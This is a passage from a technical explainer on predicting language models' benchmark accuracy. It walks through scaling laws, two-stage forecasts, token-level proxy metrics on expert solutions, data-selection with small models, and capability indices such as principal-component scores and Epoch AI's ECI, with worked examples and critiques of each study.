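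Two of Min's runs show how a single task can mislead. They took the same number of training steps but processed different amounts of text at each step. The run with the lower general loss (3.128 against 3.137) also had the higher average accuracy on the eight tasks (45.2% against 44.9%), but it scored lower on HellaSwag (39.9% against 40.5%). Its average bits per byte over the eight tasks was also worse, so even smoother measures can rank models differently when they are this close.

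Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the errors on $K$ tasks are independent and of similar size, the error of the average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or about four for 17 tasks. Gadre and colleagues (2024) used this in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, where they predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks from loss on C4. The average followed a smooth curve. Lourie and colleagues later used the same project's results for the analysis in which only 39% of individual tasks had a close fit, so an average can follow a regular trend even when many of the tasks in it do not.

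In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) measured the difference on models from eleven architectures, extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in BIG-Bench, the larger collection it comes from. Both errors are larger than those of the model ladder, despite the shorter extrapolation, probably because the models did not share one training recipe.

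In practice, errors on different tasks are not fully independent, so averaging reduces them less than the square-root rule predicts. If a model family learns more slowly than expected, it will fall short on many tasks at once, and averaging does not remove that shared error. A forecast of the average score also does not show whether a model will cross a threshold on one dangerous task, which a safety team may most want to know.

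### Forecasting accuracy directly

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems that software marks by running the code, and the *pass rate* on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law in compute to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training finished.

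The method works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's graph shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Most of the other predictions were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report also notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale, even when the group improves smoothly.

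Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied a similar law to whole benchmarks. The team, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their law relates accuracy $Q$ to training compute $C$ with two fitted constants for each benchmark:

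$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This formula lets accuracy fall to zero, which does not suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns marks. For those, Krajewski and colleagues replace $Q$ with

$$Q'=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{random}}}{1-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. They estimate $Q_{\text{random}}$ from ten tiny models that have learned almost nothing.

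Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a model has a corrected accuracy of 50%. The negative logarithm of 0.5 is 0.693. Increasing compute tenfold divides this by $10^{0.2}$, or 1.58, which leaves 0.437. The forecast corrected accuracy is therefore $e^{-0.437}$, or about 65%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 76%. On a four-option test where guessing earns 25%, corrected scores of 50% and 65% correspond to ordinary scores of 62.5% and about 73%.

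The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis, and it is always steepest at a corrected accuracy of $1/e$, or 37%. A logistic curve can be steepest anywhere, but fitting it takes another constant. How quickly scores rise with compute depends heavily on the exponent. The columns in the table of fitted constants seem to be mislabelled, since the values as labelled would make every score nearly perfect. If the columns are really $e^{-\alpha}$ and $\ln A$, the exponents run from about 0.13 for WebQS, a test of factual questions, to 0.37 for GSM8K. Ten times the compute would then raise a score of 50% to 60% on WebQS and to 75% on GSM8K.

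To test the law, the team fitted it to runs with up to $6\times10^{21}$ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average absolute error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The team also tested the *broken neural scaling law*, a more flexible formula with six constants that lets a power law change slope partway. Its average error was higher, at 2.5 points, but it did better than the simple law on six of the twelve benchmarks.

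Krajewski and colleagues also applied the law to an average of ten benchmarks, and their prediction was off by 1.2 points on the corrected scale. Their errors when predicting the same ten benchmarks separately come to about 2.2 points when converted to that scale. Averaging roughly halved the error, whereas it would have reduced independent errors by about two thirds.

The compute law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, in this case 20. Developers often train a model on far more text than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For such models the team gave size and data separate terms:

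$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The average error was 1.8 points on the held-out runs, which had 160 tokens per parameter or more than $6\times10^{21}$ operations. Another version, for repeated attempts at HumanEval problems, was off by 2.8 points.

### Why an extra curve can make a forecast worse

Krajewski and colleagues built two-stage forecasts from their own models and compared them with the direct law. On the larger held-out models, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for two-stage prediction with a logistic accuracy curve. These averages match the results for only five benchmarks (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although the paper's description suggests that the comparison covers all of them. All five are multiple-choice tests, so the result may not hold for code or open-ended mathematics.

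The researchers blame the way errors compound. For a small error in the predicted loss,

$$\text{error in accuracy}\approx(\text{slope of accuracy curve})\times(\text{error in loss})+(\text{error of accuracy curve})$$

A close fit between the accuracy curve and the small models' results is poor evidence that the whole forecast, from compute to loss to accuracy, will extrapolate. The forecaster fits the curve to the small models' measured losses, but has to use a predicted loss for a large model. Any error in that loss leads to an error in the predicted accuracy, especially where the curve is steep.

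Krajewski and colleagues report that two-stage fits often matched the training data better but extrapolated worse. On ARC Challenge, the logistic two-stage version fitted the smaller runs more closely than the broken neural scaling law did but predicted the larger runs less accurately. In their averages, however, the direct law both extrapolated better and fitted the training data better, with an R-squared of 0.986 against 0.974 for the logistic two-stage version.

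The model ladder casts doubt on whether the direct method is always better. Its two-stage forecasts missed by about 4 points over a far longer extrapolation than Apple's. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from model size and data in one step, the average error was more than 30 points. However, the studies use different benchmarks and handle weak models differently, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Neither result establishes which method a developer should prefer when extrapolating as far as the ladder did. A developer can test both on its own mid-sized model before relying on either for a large one.

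### How far the forecasts reach

The most accurate of these forecasts extrapolate over a modest range of compute. Apple's largest runs used about $3.8\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A formula that predicts well at 6.7 times the fitted compute may still have the wrong shape further out. For example, when Krajewski and colleagues let their curve level off below 100%, to allow for faulty questions, the forecast error on WebQS fell from 1.7 points to 0.3, even though the fitted ceiling was 51%, which they consider unlikely to be correct.

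The formulas also need a task on which small models have already begun to improve. Krajewski and colleagues found that fits were unreliable below an amount of compute that differed from task to task. Bhagia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, and the ladder's largest model has only 1.3 billion.

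Each set of constants applies to one mixture of training data. Apple's main mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. When the team trained on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. The training method can also matter. Min tried DiLoCo, in which groups of processors train separate copies of a model and periodically combine them. In one comparison, DiLoCo scored 45.8% on HellaSwag, against 40.7% for an ordinary run with the same number of training steps. The ordinary run had a lower general loss and fewer bits per byte on HellaSwag, so a curve predicting accuracy from either measure would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The DiLoCo figures are the best of four configurations for each measure, which exaggerates the gap, and Min considers the results inconclusive.

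All the models in the Apple and ladder experiments were *base models*, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants or agents. The ladder's target models had not finished pretraining, because OLMo 2 has a second pretraining phase on different data. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and other later training can change the relationship between compute and accuracy. They also note that they did not test *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

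Task loss applies to fewer tasks than accuracy does. It is easy to define when a question has one short correct answer. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and Krajewski and colleagues point out that the right intermediate measure for a code pass rate is not obvious. Loss on one reference solution could serve, but it averages over many routine tokens that any competent model predicts well, so some researchers look at individual tokens of an expert's solution instead.

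## Metrics built from a model's predictions on expert solutions

A worked solution to a hard problem contains many small decisions, and a model that would fail the problem on its own may still predict most of them. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure this by giving a candidate model a problem with an expert's written solution and recording the probabilities the model assigns at every token of the solution. Because the candidate doesn't write anything, one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the network, yields its predictions at all positions. Each evaluation took less than five minutes, whereas a model needed about two hours to answer 100 benchmark problems once.

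The experts in these experiments are AI models. The method needs only their text, so a human's solution could serve too.

### Eighty ways to average a solution

Patel and colleagues compute ten statistics at each token:

- the loss on the expert's token;
- *top-k accuracy*, which is 1 if the expert's token is among the model's *k* most probable tokens and 0 otherwise, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 5;
- *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary;
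- the rank of the expert's token in the model's order of preference, and one divided by that rank;
- *margin*, the gap in probability between the model's favourite token and the expert's token;
- *wrong-confidence*, the probability of the model's favourite token if it differs from the expert's, and 0 if it doesn't.

Because routine tokens dilute a plain average, the team averages each statistic in eight ways. One gives every token equal weight. Others use the probability $p$ that the candidate gives the expert's token, or $1-p$; the candidate's entropy, or one minus it; and the token's frequency in all the solutions, or one minus that. The last favours tokens whose loss is close to the average for the solution. Ten statistics and eight weightings make 80 *proxy metrics*, each with the form

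$$\Phi=\frac{\sum_t s\,m_t\,w_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$, $w_t$ is the weight, and $s$ is +1 or −1, so that a higher value always means a better model. A model's score on a task is the average of $\Phi$ over the problems.

Suppose a solution contains the three tokens "so factor it", and two models give them these probabilities:

| Expert's token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
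|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| factor | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| it | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the average loss is 0.61 for Model A and 0.77 for Model B, so $\Phi$ is −0.61 and −0.77, and A looks better. Weighting by $1-p$ reverses the order:

$$\Phi_A=-\frac{0.1(0.11)+0.8(1.61)+0.1(0.11)}{0.1+0.8+0.1}=-1.31$$

$$\Phi_B=-\frac{0.5(0.69)+0.6(0.92)+0.5(0.69)}{0.5+0.6+0.5}=-0.78$$

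Model A predicts the routine words very well but misses the important step. The weights here come from the candidate's own predictions, so "factor" carries 80% of the total weight for Model A and 37.5% for Model B. Every other weighting also uses the candidate's own predictions, except equal weights and the two based on frequency.

The team scores only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, because this predicted performance better than scoring the full text did. It also keeps solutions that reach a wrong answer, to imitate imperfect experts.

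### Ranking 18 reasoning models

Patel and colleagues first tried to rank models from different developers. They used 18 models trained for step-by-step reasoning, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six benchmarks covering competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), competitive programming (USACO) and specialist knowledge (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Three large open-weight models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, wrote the solutions.

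The team combined the 80 proxy metrics into one score using a weighted sum. It fitted the weights to pairs of models so that the model with the higher benchmark accuracy would usually get the higher score. In each round of testing, the team held out two of the six benchmarks, fitted the weights on the other four using a random 60% of the models, and then ranked all 18 models on the held-out pair. Over all 15 pairs of benchmarks and 20 random draws of models, the average rank correlation with real accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on 10 million tokens of web text.

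The benchmarks in this test were new, but about 11 of the 18 models had already contributed their scores on the other four benchmarks. A model that does well on four reasoning tests will probably do well on a fifth, so ranking those models by their average on the four known tests would be a useful baseline. Ranking all 18 by parameter count would be another, since larger models tend to do better on everything. The paper reports neither. Its result is good evidence that the method can handle a new task for familiar models, but weaker evidence that it can handle a new model.

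Web-text loss is also a weak baseline here, because the six families use different tokenizers and all the models had later training aimed at reasoning rather than at predicting web pages. The tokenizer differences also affect the proxy metrics, though, so they can't account for the whole gap.

The ranking also depends on having real scores for several related benchmarks. When the team hid three benchmarks and fitted on half the models, the correlation fell only to 0.74. When it hid five and fitted on the remaining one, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models it used.

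### Why no single statistic was enough

A single fixed statistic would be much more convenient for a developer than a fitted combination of 80. Patel and colleagues chose the best one using every model's score on every benchmark, which gives an upper limit on how well any single metric in the set could do. Its correlation averaged only 0.62, ranging from 0.43 on HMMT to 0.81 on SuperGPQA. When they chose the metric without the hidden benchmarks, the average fell to 0.54.

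The winning metric was top-1 accuracy weighted by one minus token frequency. Patel and colleagues attribute its success to the extra weight on rare tokens, such as technical terms and key quantities, where models differ most. But the weighting may matter less than they suggest. If frequency means a token's share of all the text, a common token that makes up 5% of the text still gets a weight of 0.95, while a rare one gets nearly 1. The metric would then be almost the same as plain top-1 accuracy, which was also among the metrics chosen most often in the held-out test.

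Combining metrics helped far more than changing the weights. A weighted sum of three metrics reached 0.88 when it was chosen using all the scores. The sum added two measures of how the candidate spreads its probability, one concentrated on tokens where it disagreed with the expert and the other on tokens where it was confident. It subtracted top-5 accuracy on common tokens, which Patel and colleagues interpret as a discount for easy agreement. Several metrics together can distinguish a model that follows the expert through the hard steps from one that only gets the routine words right, which a single metric can't do.

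Part of the 0.88 comes from searching. Three metrics can be chosen from 80 in 82,160 ways, and the team tried many coefficients for each choice, with only 18 models and six benchmarks to judge them by. On hidden benchmarks, the three-metric method reached 0.78, still far above any single metric.

### Choosing training text with tiny models

Developers often need to know only which of several corpora will produce the best model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a collection of models to test such choices, which Lourie and colleagues also used for their comparison of datasets. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They measure success by *decision accuracy*, the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora for which results from the small models correctly predict which corpus produces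 the better 1-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would score about 50%.

Ranking the corpora by the benchmark accuracy of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. Eight versions of two-stage prediction, fitted to several sizes of model, did no better for the same compute. Ranking is easier than forecasting a score, because a method that overestimates every corpus's score by 5 points still puts the corpora in the right order.

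Smaller models could make these predictions if the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer. On benchmarks including MMLU and HellaSwag, such measures predicted more than 80% of the pairs correctly with 0.01% of the large model's compute. On five tasks, raw probabilities worked better at small sizes than measures that penalise probability on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, but very small models seem to predict those probabilities too erratically for that information to help.

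Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, replaced the benchmark's short answer with an expert model's written reasoning. Their method, *rBridge*, also weights each token by the expert's confidence:

$$\text{rBridge loss}(t)=-\ln p(t)\times q(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the small model's probability for the token and $q(t)$ is the expert's. Koh and colleagues spread the expert's probabilities over individual letters and average them within each of the small model's tokens, so the two models can use different tokenizers. They then rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1. The weights are therefore the same for every candidate, unlike most of the weightings that Patel and colleagues use.

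On the DataDecide corpora, rBridge reached 80.8% decision accuracy for ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Five earlier measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match it.

Most of rBridge's benefit seems to come from using the expert's written reasoning, with little from weighting the loss. In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the average error was 5.2 percentage points with loss on the benchmark's own answers, 1.46 with unweighted loss on the expert's reasoning, and 1.38 with rBridge. They suggest that a small model's loss is less erratic on continuous reasoning than on a bare answer because the reasoning is more like pretraining text. They measured these errors on randomly held-out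 amounts of training data, which mostly tests interpolation.

A harder test applied the fitted curves to a second corpus to predict the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model. The average error was 2.5 points with the weights and 3.4 without them. rBridge's error on CommonsenseQA was 9.7 points, but its predictions ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues did even better at predicting how the 25 corpora rank by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B. Top-5 accuracy weighted by token frequency ordered more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly with about one hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the large model's compute to do as well, hence the claimed 10,000-fold saving.

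That figure comes from a comparison with the weakest alternative. The advantage over rBridge, or over the probability measures of Magnusson and colleagues, is much smaller. The researchers also seem to have picked their best metric after seeing how all 80 ranked the same corpora, so someone choosing a metric in advance should expect lower accuracy. Their best metric, agreement on common tokens, had a minus sign in the best combination for ranking reasoning models. High agreement is a good sign in a tiny model that is still learning to write, but it distinguishes poorly between strong reasoners.

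### Forecasting the rest of a training run

The third experiment followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and used the curves to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points when they predicted from a proxy metric, 5.9 from loss on web text, and 5.5 from compute alone.

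| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy metric had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its average error is lower because it made no very large errors, while each of the other two missed by more than 10 points on two benchmarks. The team chose the metric for each benchmark using only the early checkpoints, which is fair, and chose a different one every time. Nine of the ten were forms of top-k accuracy.

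The comparison also seems to use the proxy metric and loss values measured at the final checkpoint. A developer at step 80,000 would have neither and would have to forecast them first. Patel and colleagues showed separately that proxy metrics follow a power law during training. They fitted a curve up to step 350,000 and predicted the values at roughly four times the compute, with a typical error of 3% of the metric's range. But they didn't chain the two forecasts together over the 18-fold range, and errors in the first forecast can grow in the second, as Krajewski and colleagues found with two-stage prediction.

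In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to extrapolate a model's benchmark accuracy, instead of choosing a curve to fit. The network's inputs are the benchmark scores from the first part of a training run and the model's individual probabilities on 256,000 tokens of web text, rather than their average. The network can therefore distinguish a model that is moderately wrong on every token from one with the same average loss that is nearly perfect on most tokens but very wrong on a few.

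Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 runs from the DataDecide collection, then had it predict the rest of runs outside the training set from their first fifth. Over 66 tasks the average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves. It also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7%. The test runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest in its training data had 1 billion.

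Individual token losses contributed little to this improvement. A version of the network without any loss information achieved about 90% of it, so the token losses account for less than 0.2 of the 1.6 points. They helped more on a few tasks, such as HellaSwag, where they cut the network's error from 0.9 points to 0.5. Giving the network the average loss instead of the token losses was no better than giving it the accuracy record alone.

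The comparison with logistic curves isn't quite equal, because the two methods had different information. The curves had the true average loss at every later checkpoint, which no forecaster would have, but none of the new run's own scores. The network had the first fifth of those scores. Early scores alone aren't enough to beat the logistic curves, since a general-purpose curve predictor that also had them did no better. The network can't help a developer whose small or early models still score at chance, which is where expert solutions are most useful. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks.

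### Access, experts and scale

All these methods need the candidate's token probabilities, which its developer has but outsiders usually don't, given what Hsiao reports about the commercial services. Entropy requires the whole distribution over the vocabulary. Top-5 accuracy requires only the five most probable tokens, so it could work with a more limited service if that service scores text supplied by the user.

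The largest model in the ranking experiment had 70 billion parameters, and a developer can find a stronger model to act as the expert for models like that. People would have to write the solutions for the strongest model in the world, because no stronger model exists. Patel and colleagues think specialists working with AI could do this in fields such as drug discovery, but they haven't tested how well the method works with human solutions or how quickly it gets worse when the solutions are poor.

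A model may also score higher than its ability warrants because it resembles the expert. Nine of the 18 candidates are Qwen3 models or derive from one, and Qwen3-Next-80B was one of the three experts. Models from the same family may phrase their reasoning similarly. Averaging over three experts reduces this effect, and repeating the ranking with experts from model families not among the candidates would show how large it is.

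Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show their success rates, which many forecasters want to know. Three models that score 20%, 21% and 22% have the same order as three that score 20%, 60% and 90%. Patel and colleagues' combined score has no unit, and converting it into a success rate would require some models' real results on the new benchmark. A safety team can't use a model's rank to determine whether the model will succeed at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts or once in two.

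### Following a solution and producing one

These metrics measure how well a model follows an expert's reasoning. The model predicts each token from the expert's preceding text, so its own mistakes never accumulate. They can accumulate when the model solves a problem alone, so a small difference in agreement with the expert can lead to a large difference in results. Suppose a problem has 20 crucial steps and the model can't recover from an error. If it takes each step correctly with a probability of 0.90, it completes all 20 in only 12% of attempts. At 0.95 per step, it completes them in 36%.

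An average can also hide the one step that decides the outcome. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a base model with a stronger reasoning model at every token to find where the base model leaves the better path, and concludes that correcting a few tokens can restore the reasoning. If success depends on a handful of tokens, weighting matters, because those tokens are a tiny part of the 1,000 in the average. The expert's confidence is not a reliable way to find them, because the expert may be unsure which of two good routes to take at a decisive token, and rBridge would then give that token a low weight.

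A model that favours a different valid proof from the expert's will score lower where the two proofs diverge, even though it has made no error. Predicting the last 1,000 tokens of a solution may also partly test whether a model can summarise, because the earlier text may already contain most of the reasoning, and sometimes the answer.

The correlation of 0.81 is the best evidence against these worries. The benchmark scores behind it came from models that wrote their own solutions, so in this group of models, on problems with a single answer, those better at following an expert's solution are evidently also better at producing their own. Training mainly to imitate experts' text could weaken the correlation, because models might learn to write like experts faster than they learn to solve problems.

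Agents are harder to evaluate this way because their actions change what happens next. A wrong command produces an error message, and a good agent reads it and tries something else. A recording of an expert's successful run contains few such errors, and none of the candidate model's own, so it reveals little about how well the model recovers. Averaging over a run can also hide signs of failure. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) traces entropy through 500 runs of a coding agent, half of them successful. Entropy was high while the agent reasoned and fell sharply when it began to write a command or code. In failing steps, entropy was higher than usual during the reasoning but lower than usual during the action, so the two differences cancelled out when pooled. The study measured entropy on the agent's own text, not an expert's, but a proxy metric that averages over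 a whole run could have the same problem.

Patel and colleagues list agent tasks among those they have not tested. A direct test would compute the metrics on recordings of expert runs, separately for reasoning and action, and compare the resulting ranking with success rates from real rollouts. Collecting those rollouts takes far more compute than a forward pass.

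## Capability scores fitted to many benchmarks

People outside a company seldom see its models' token probabilities, but they can usually find benchmark scores, which developers and independent testers have published for hundreds of models. Individual benchmarks saturate, so researchers have tried to build a longer-lasting scale by combining many of them into a *capability score*, one number for each model.

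### A weighted average

The simplest way to combine benchmark scores is to take a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes one called the Intelligence Index, along with the results on each evaluation. Readers can see where a model gained or lost points and can recompute the total with different weights.

When models saturate one of the tests in an index, the publisher has to replace it with a harder one, which changes every model's score. The table shows an invented index of three equally weighted tests before and after such a change.

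| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old maths test | 95 | 90 |
| Coding test | 60 | 58 |
| Science test | 40 | 44 |
| Index with the old maths test | 65 | 64 |
| New maths test | 20 | 35 |
| Index with the new maths test | 40 | 46 |

Model A's score falls by 25 points and Model B's by 18, which reverses their ranking even though neither model has changed. Scores from different versions of such an index are therefore not directly comparable. To make them comparable, the publisher has to run older models on the new tests, which costs money and is impossible for models that developers have withdrawn.

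An average also counts five points on a nearly solved test the same as five points on a test that almost every model fails. It requires a result for every model on every test, because leaving out a hard test would otherwise raise a model's average.

### Principal components

Ruan and colleagues calculated the weights from the scores themselves. They wanted to study how abilities grow with scale without paying to train models. A single family of open-weight models usually comes in only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve, so they pooled 77 pretrained models from 21 families. They collected each model's results on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.

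This gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most across models, called the first *principal component*. Each later component is the combination that varies most among those at right angles to all earlier ones. (Two combinations are at right angles if multiplying their weights benchmark by benchmark and adding the products gives zero.)

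Suppose there are two benchmarks, and the first component has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and the second has weights of −0.6 and 0.8. For a model that scores 20 points above average on the first benchmark and 10 above on the second, the first component is 0.8 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 22, and the second is −0.6 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = −4. The model is well above average overall and scores slightly higher on the first benchmark than the first component alone would predict.

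In the real data, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores and the first three for about 97%. The first was close to a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. The 80% figure is weak evidence that language models have a single general ability, because the models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and nearly any two measures of quality correlate over such a range.

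Within each family, the components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log(\text{compute}_m)+\nu_f$$

Here $S_m$ is the list of component values for model $m$, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are constants for its family $f$. Within families, the fit for the first component had an R-squared above 0.9. The constants describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability, which varies widely between families. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used about 17 times as much training compute as Microsoft's Phi-2, yet it scored 31% on MMLU and Phi-2 scored 58%. Part of Phi-2's advantage may be due to its compute figure, which leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

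One more formula connects the components to a new task:

$$\text{error}_m\approx h\,\sigma(\beta\cdot S_m+a),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights $\beta$ set how much each component matters for this task, $a$ shifts the curve sideways, and $h$ sets its maximum (it came out as 1 in most experiments). The formula does not include the model family, so it predicts the same result on the new task for two models with the same component values, even if one of them needed ten times the compute.

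To use the method, a forecaster tests some weaker models on the new task, fits $\beta$ and $a$, and then predicts a stronger model's performance from its scores on the eight standard benchmarks. To make the result easier to read, Ruan and colleagues express it as the training compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well.

### Emergent tasks and agents

In their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. A steep S-curve looks like a jump when a graph shows only five models, but with dozens the rise was visibly smooth. The researchers could often use models that scored only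 slightly above chance to forecast where the rise would occur.

Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, but compute is a weak baseline because model families differ so much in efficiency. On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the models used for fitting were already nearly perfect under the original compute limit, so the team cut that limit to a quarter. They also dropped GSM8K from the standard benchmarks because its school maths problems may test the same arithmetic.

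The better evidence comes from models that did not exist when Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in the Llama 3 family. They report that the predictions held up.

They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. They used chat models and held out the top 10%, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10 points lower than the held-out models. HumanEval had a large weight on both benchmarks, which suggests that programming skill matters for agents.

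This test provides limited evidence because it has only a handful of held-out models, and most of the commercial models' standard benchmark scores came from their developers' own documents. Claude 2 had no HellaSwag or Winogrande result, so the method estimated those from the model's other scores. The result supports the idea that simple benchmarks help predict how models perform as agents, but it can't establish how well they predict the performance of agents that work for hours.

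Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict the gain that stronger models get on GSM8K from writing out their reasoning. That gain grew markedly with capability, while the extra benefit of sampling five solutions and taking the most common answer grew much less. Twelve of the 47 models, selected to minimise the expected prediction error, were enough to reproduce these trends, so someone with a new technique doesn't need to test it on every model.

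All these predictions use the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. To forecast a future model's performance, a forecaster would first have to extrapolate its components from compute, using the constants of its model family, whose training recipe may change. Any error in that extrapolation would carry over into the predicted task score, as in two-stage prediction.

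The components also have a ceiling, because they are fixed sums of eight scores and a model that scores close to 100% on all eight has little room to improve. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose smoothly across at least five orders of magnitude in compute, a far wider range than any one of the benchmarks covers, but extending it further requires harder tests. Every model, old or new, would then need results on both the old and new tests. The original table was missing fewer than 1% of its values, and no public collection that spans many years of benchmarks is nearly as complete.

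### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Schools and exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different papers. *Item response theory* does this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that success on hard questions counts for more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

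$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b]\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b[C_m-D_b]}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point, and it depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty.

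Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles unrelated to ARC Challenge, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which the logistic function converts to 59%. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which converts to 72%.

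| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models with capability scores near 145 much better than WeirdML does, but it is useful over a much narrower range. Models at 120 and 125 would score about 0.5% and 1% on ARC-AGI, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

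Several benchmarks together can cover a wider range of capability than any one of them. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, with 39 benchmarks and 147 models, Llama 2 7B had an ECI of 98 and solved 17% of GSM8K. The first GPT-4 had an ECI of 126 and solved 92% of GSM8K, but only 1% of the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, solved 87% of the OTIS Mock AIME and 25% of FrontierMath, which has harder problems.

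### How overlapping models join benchmarks

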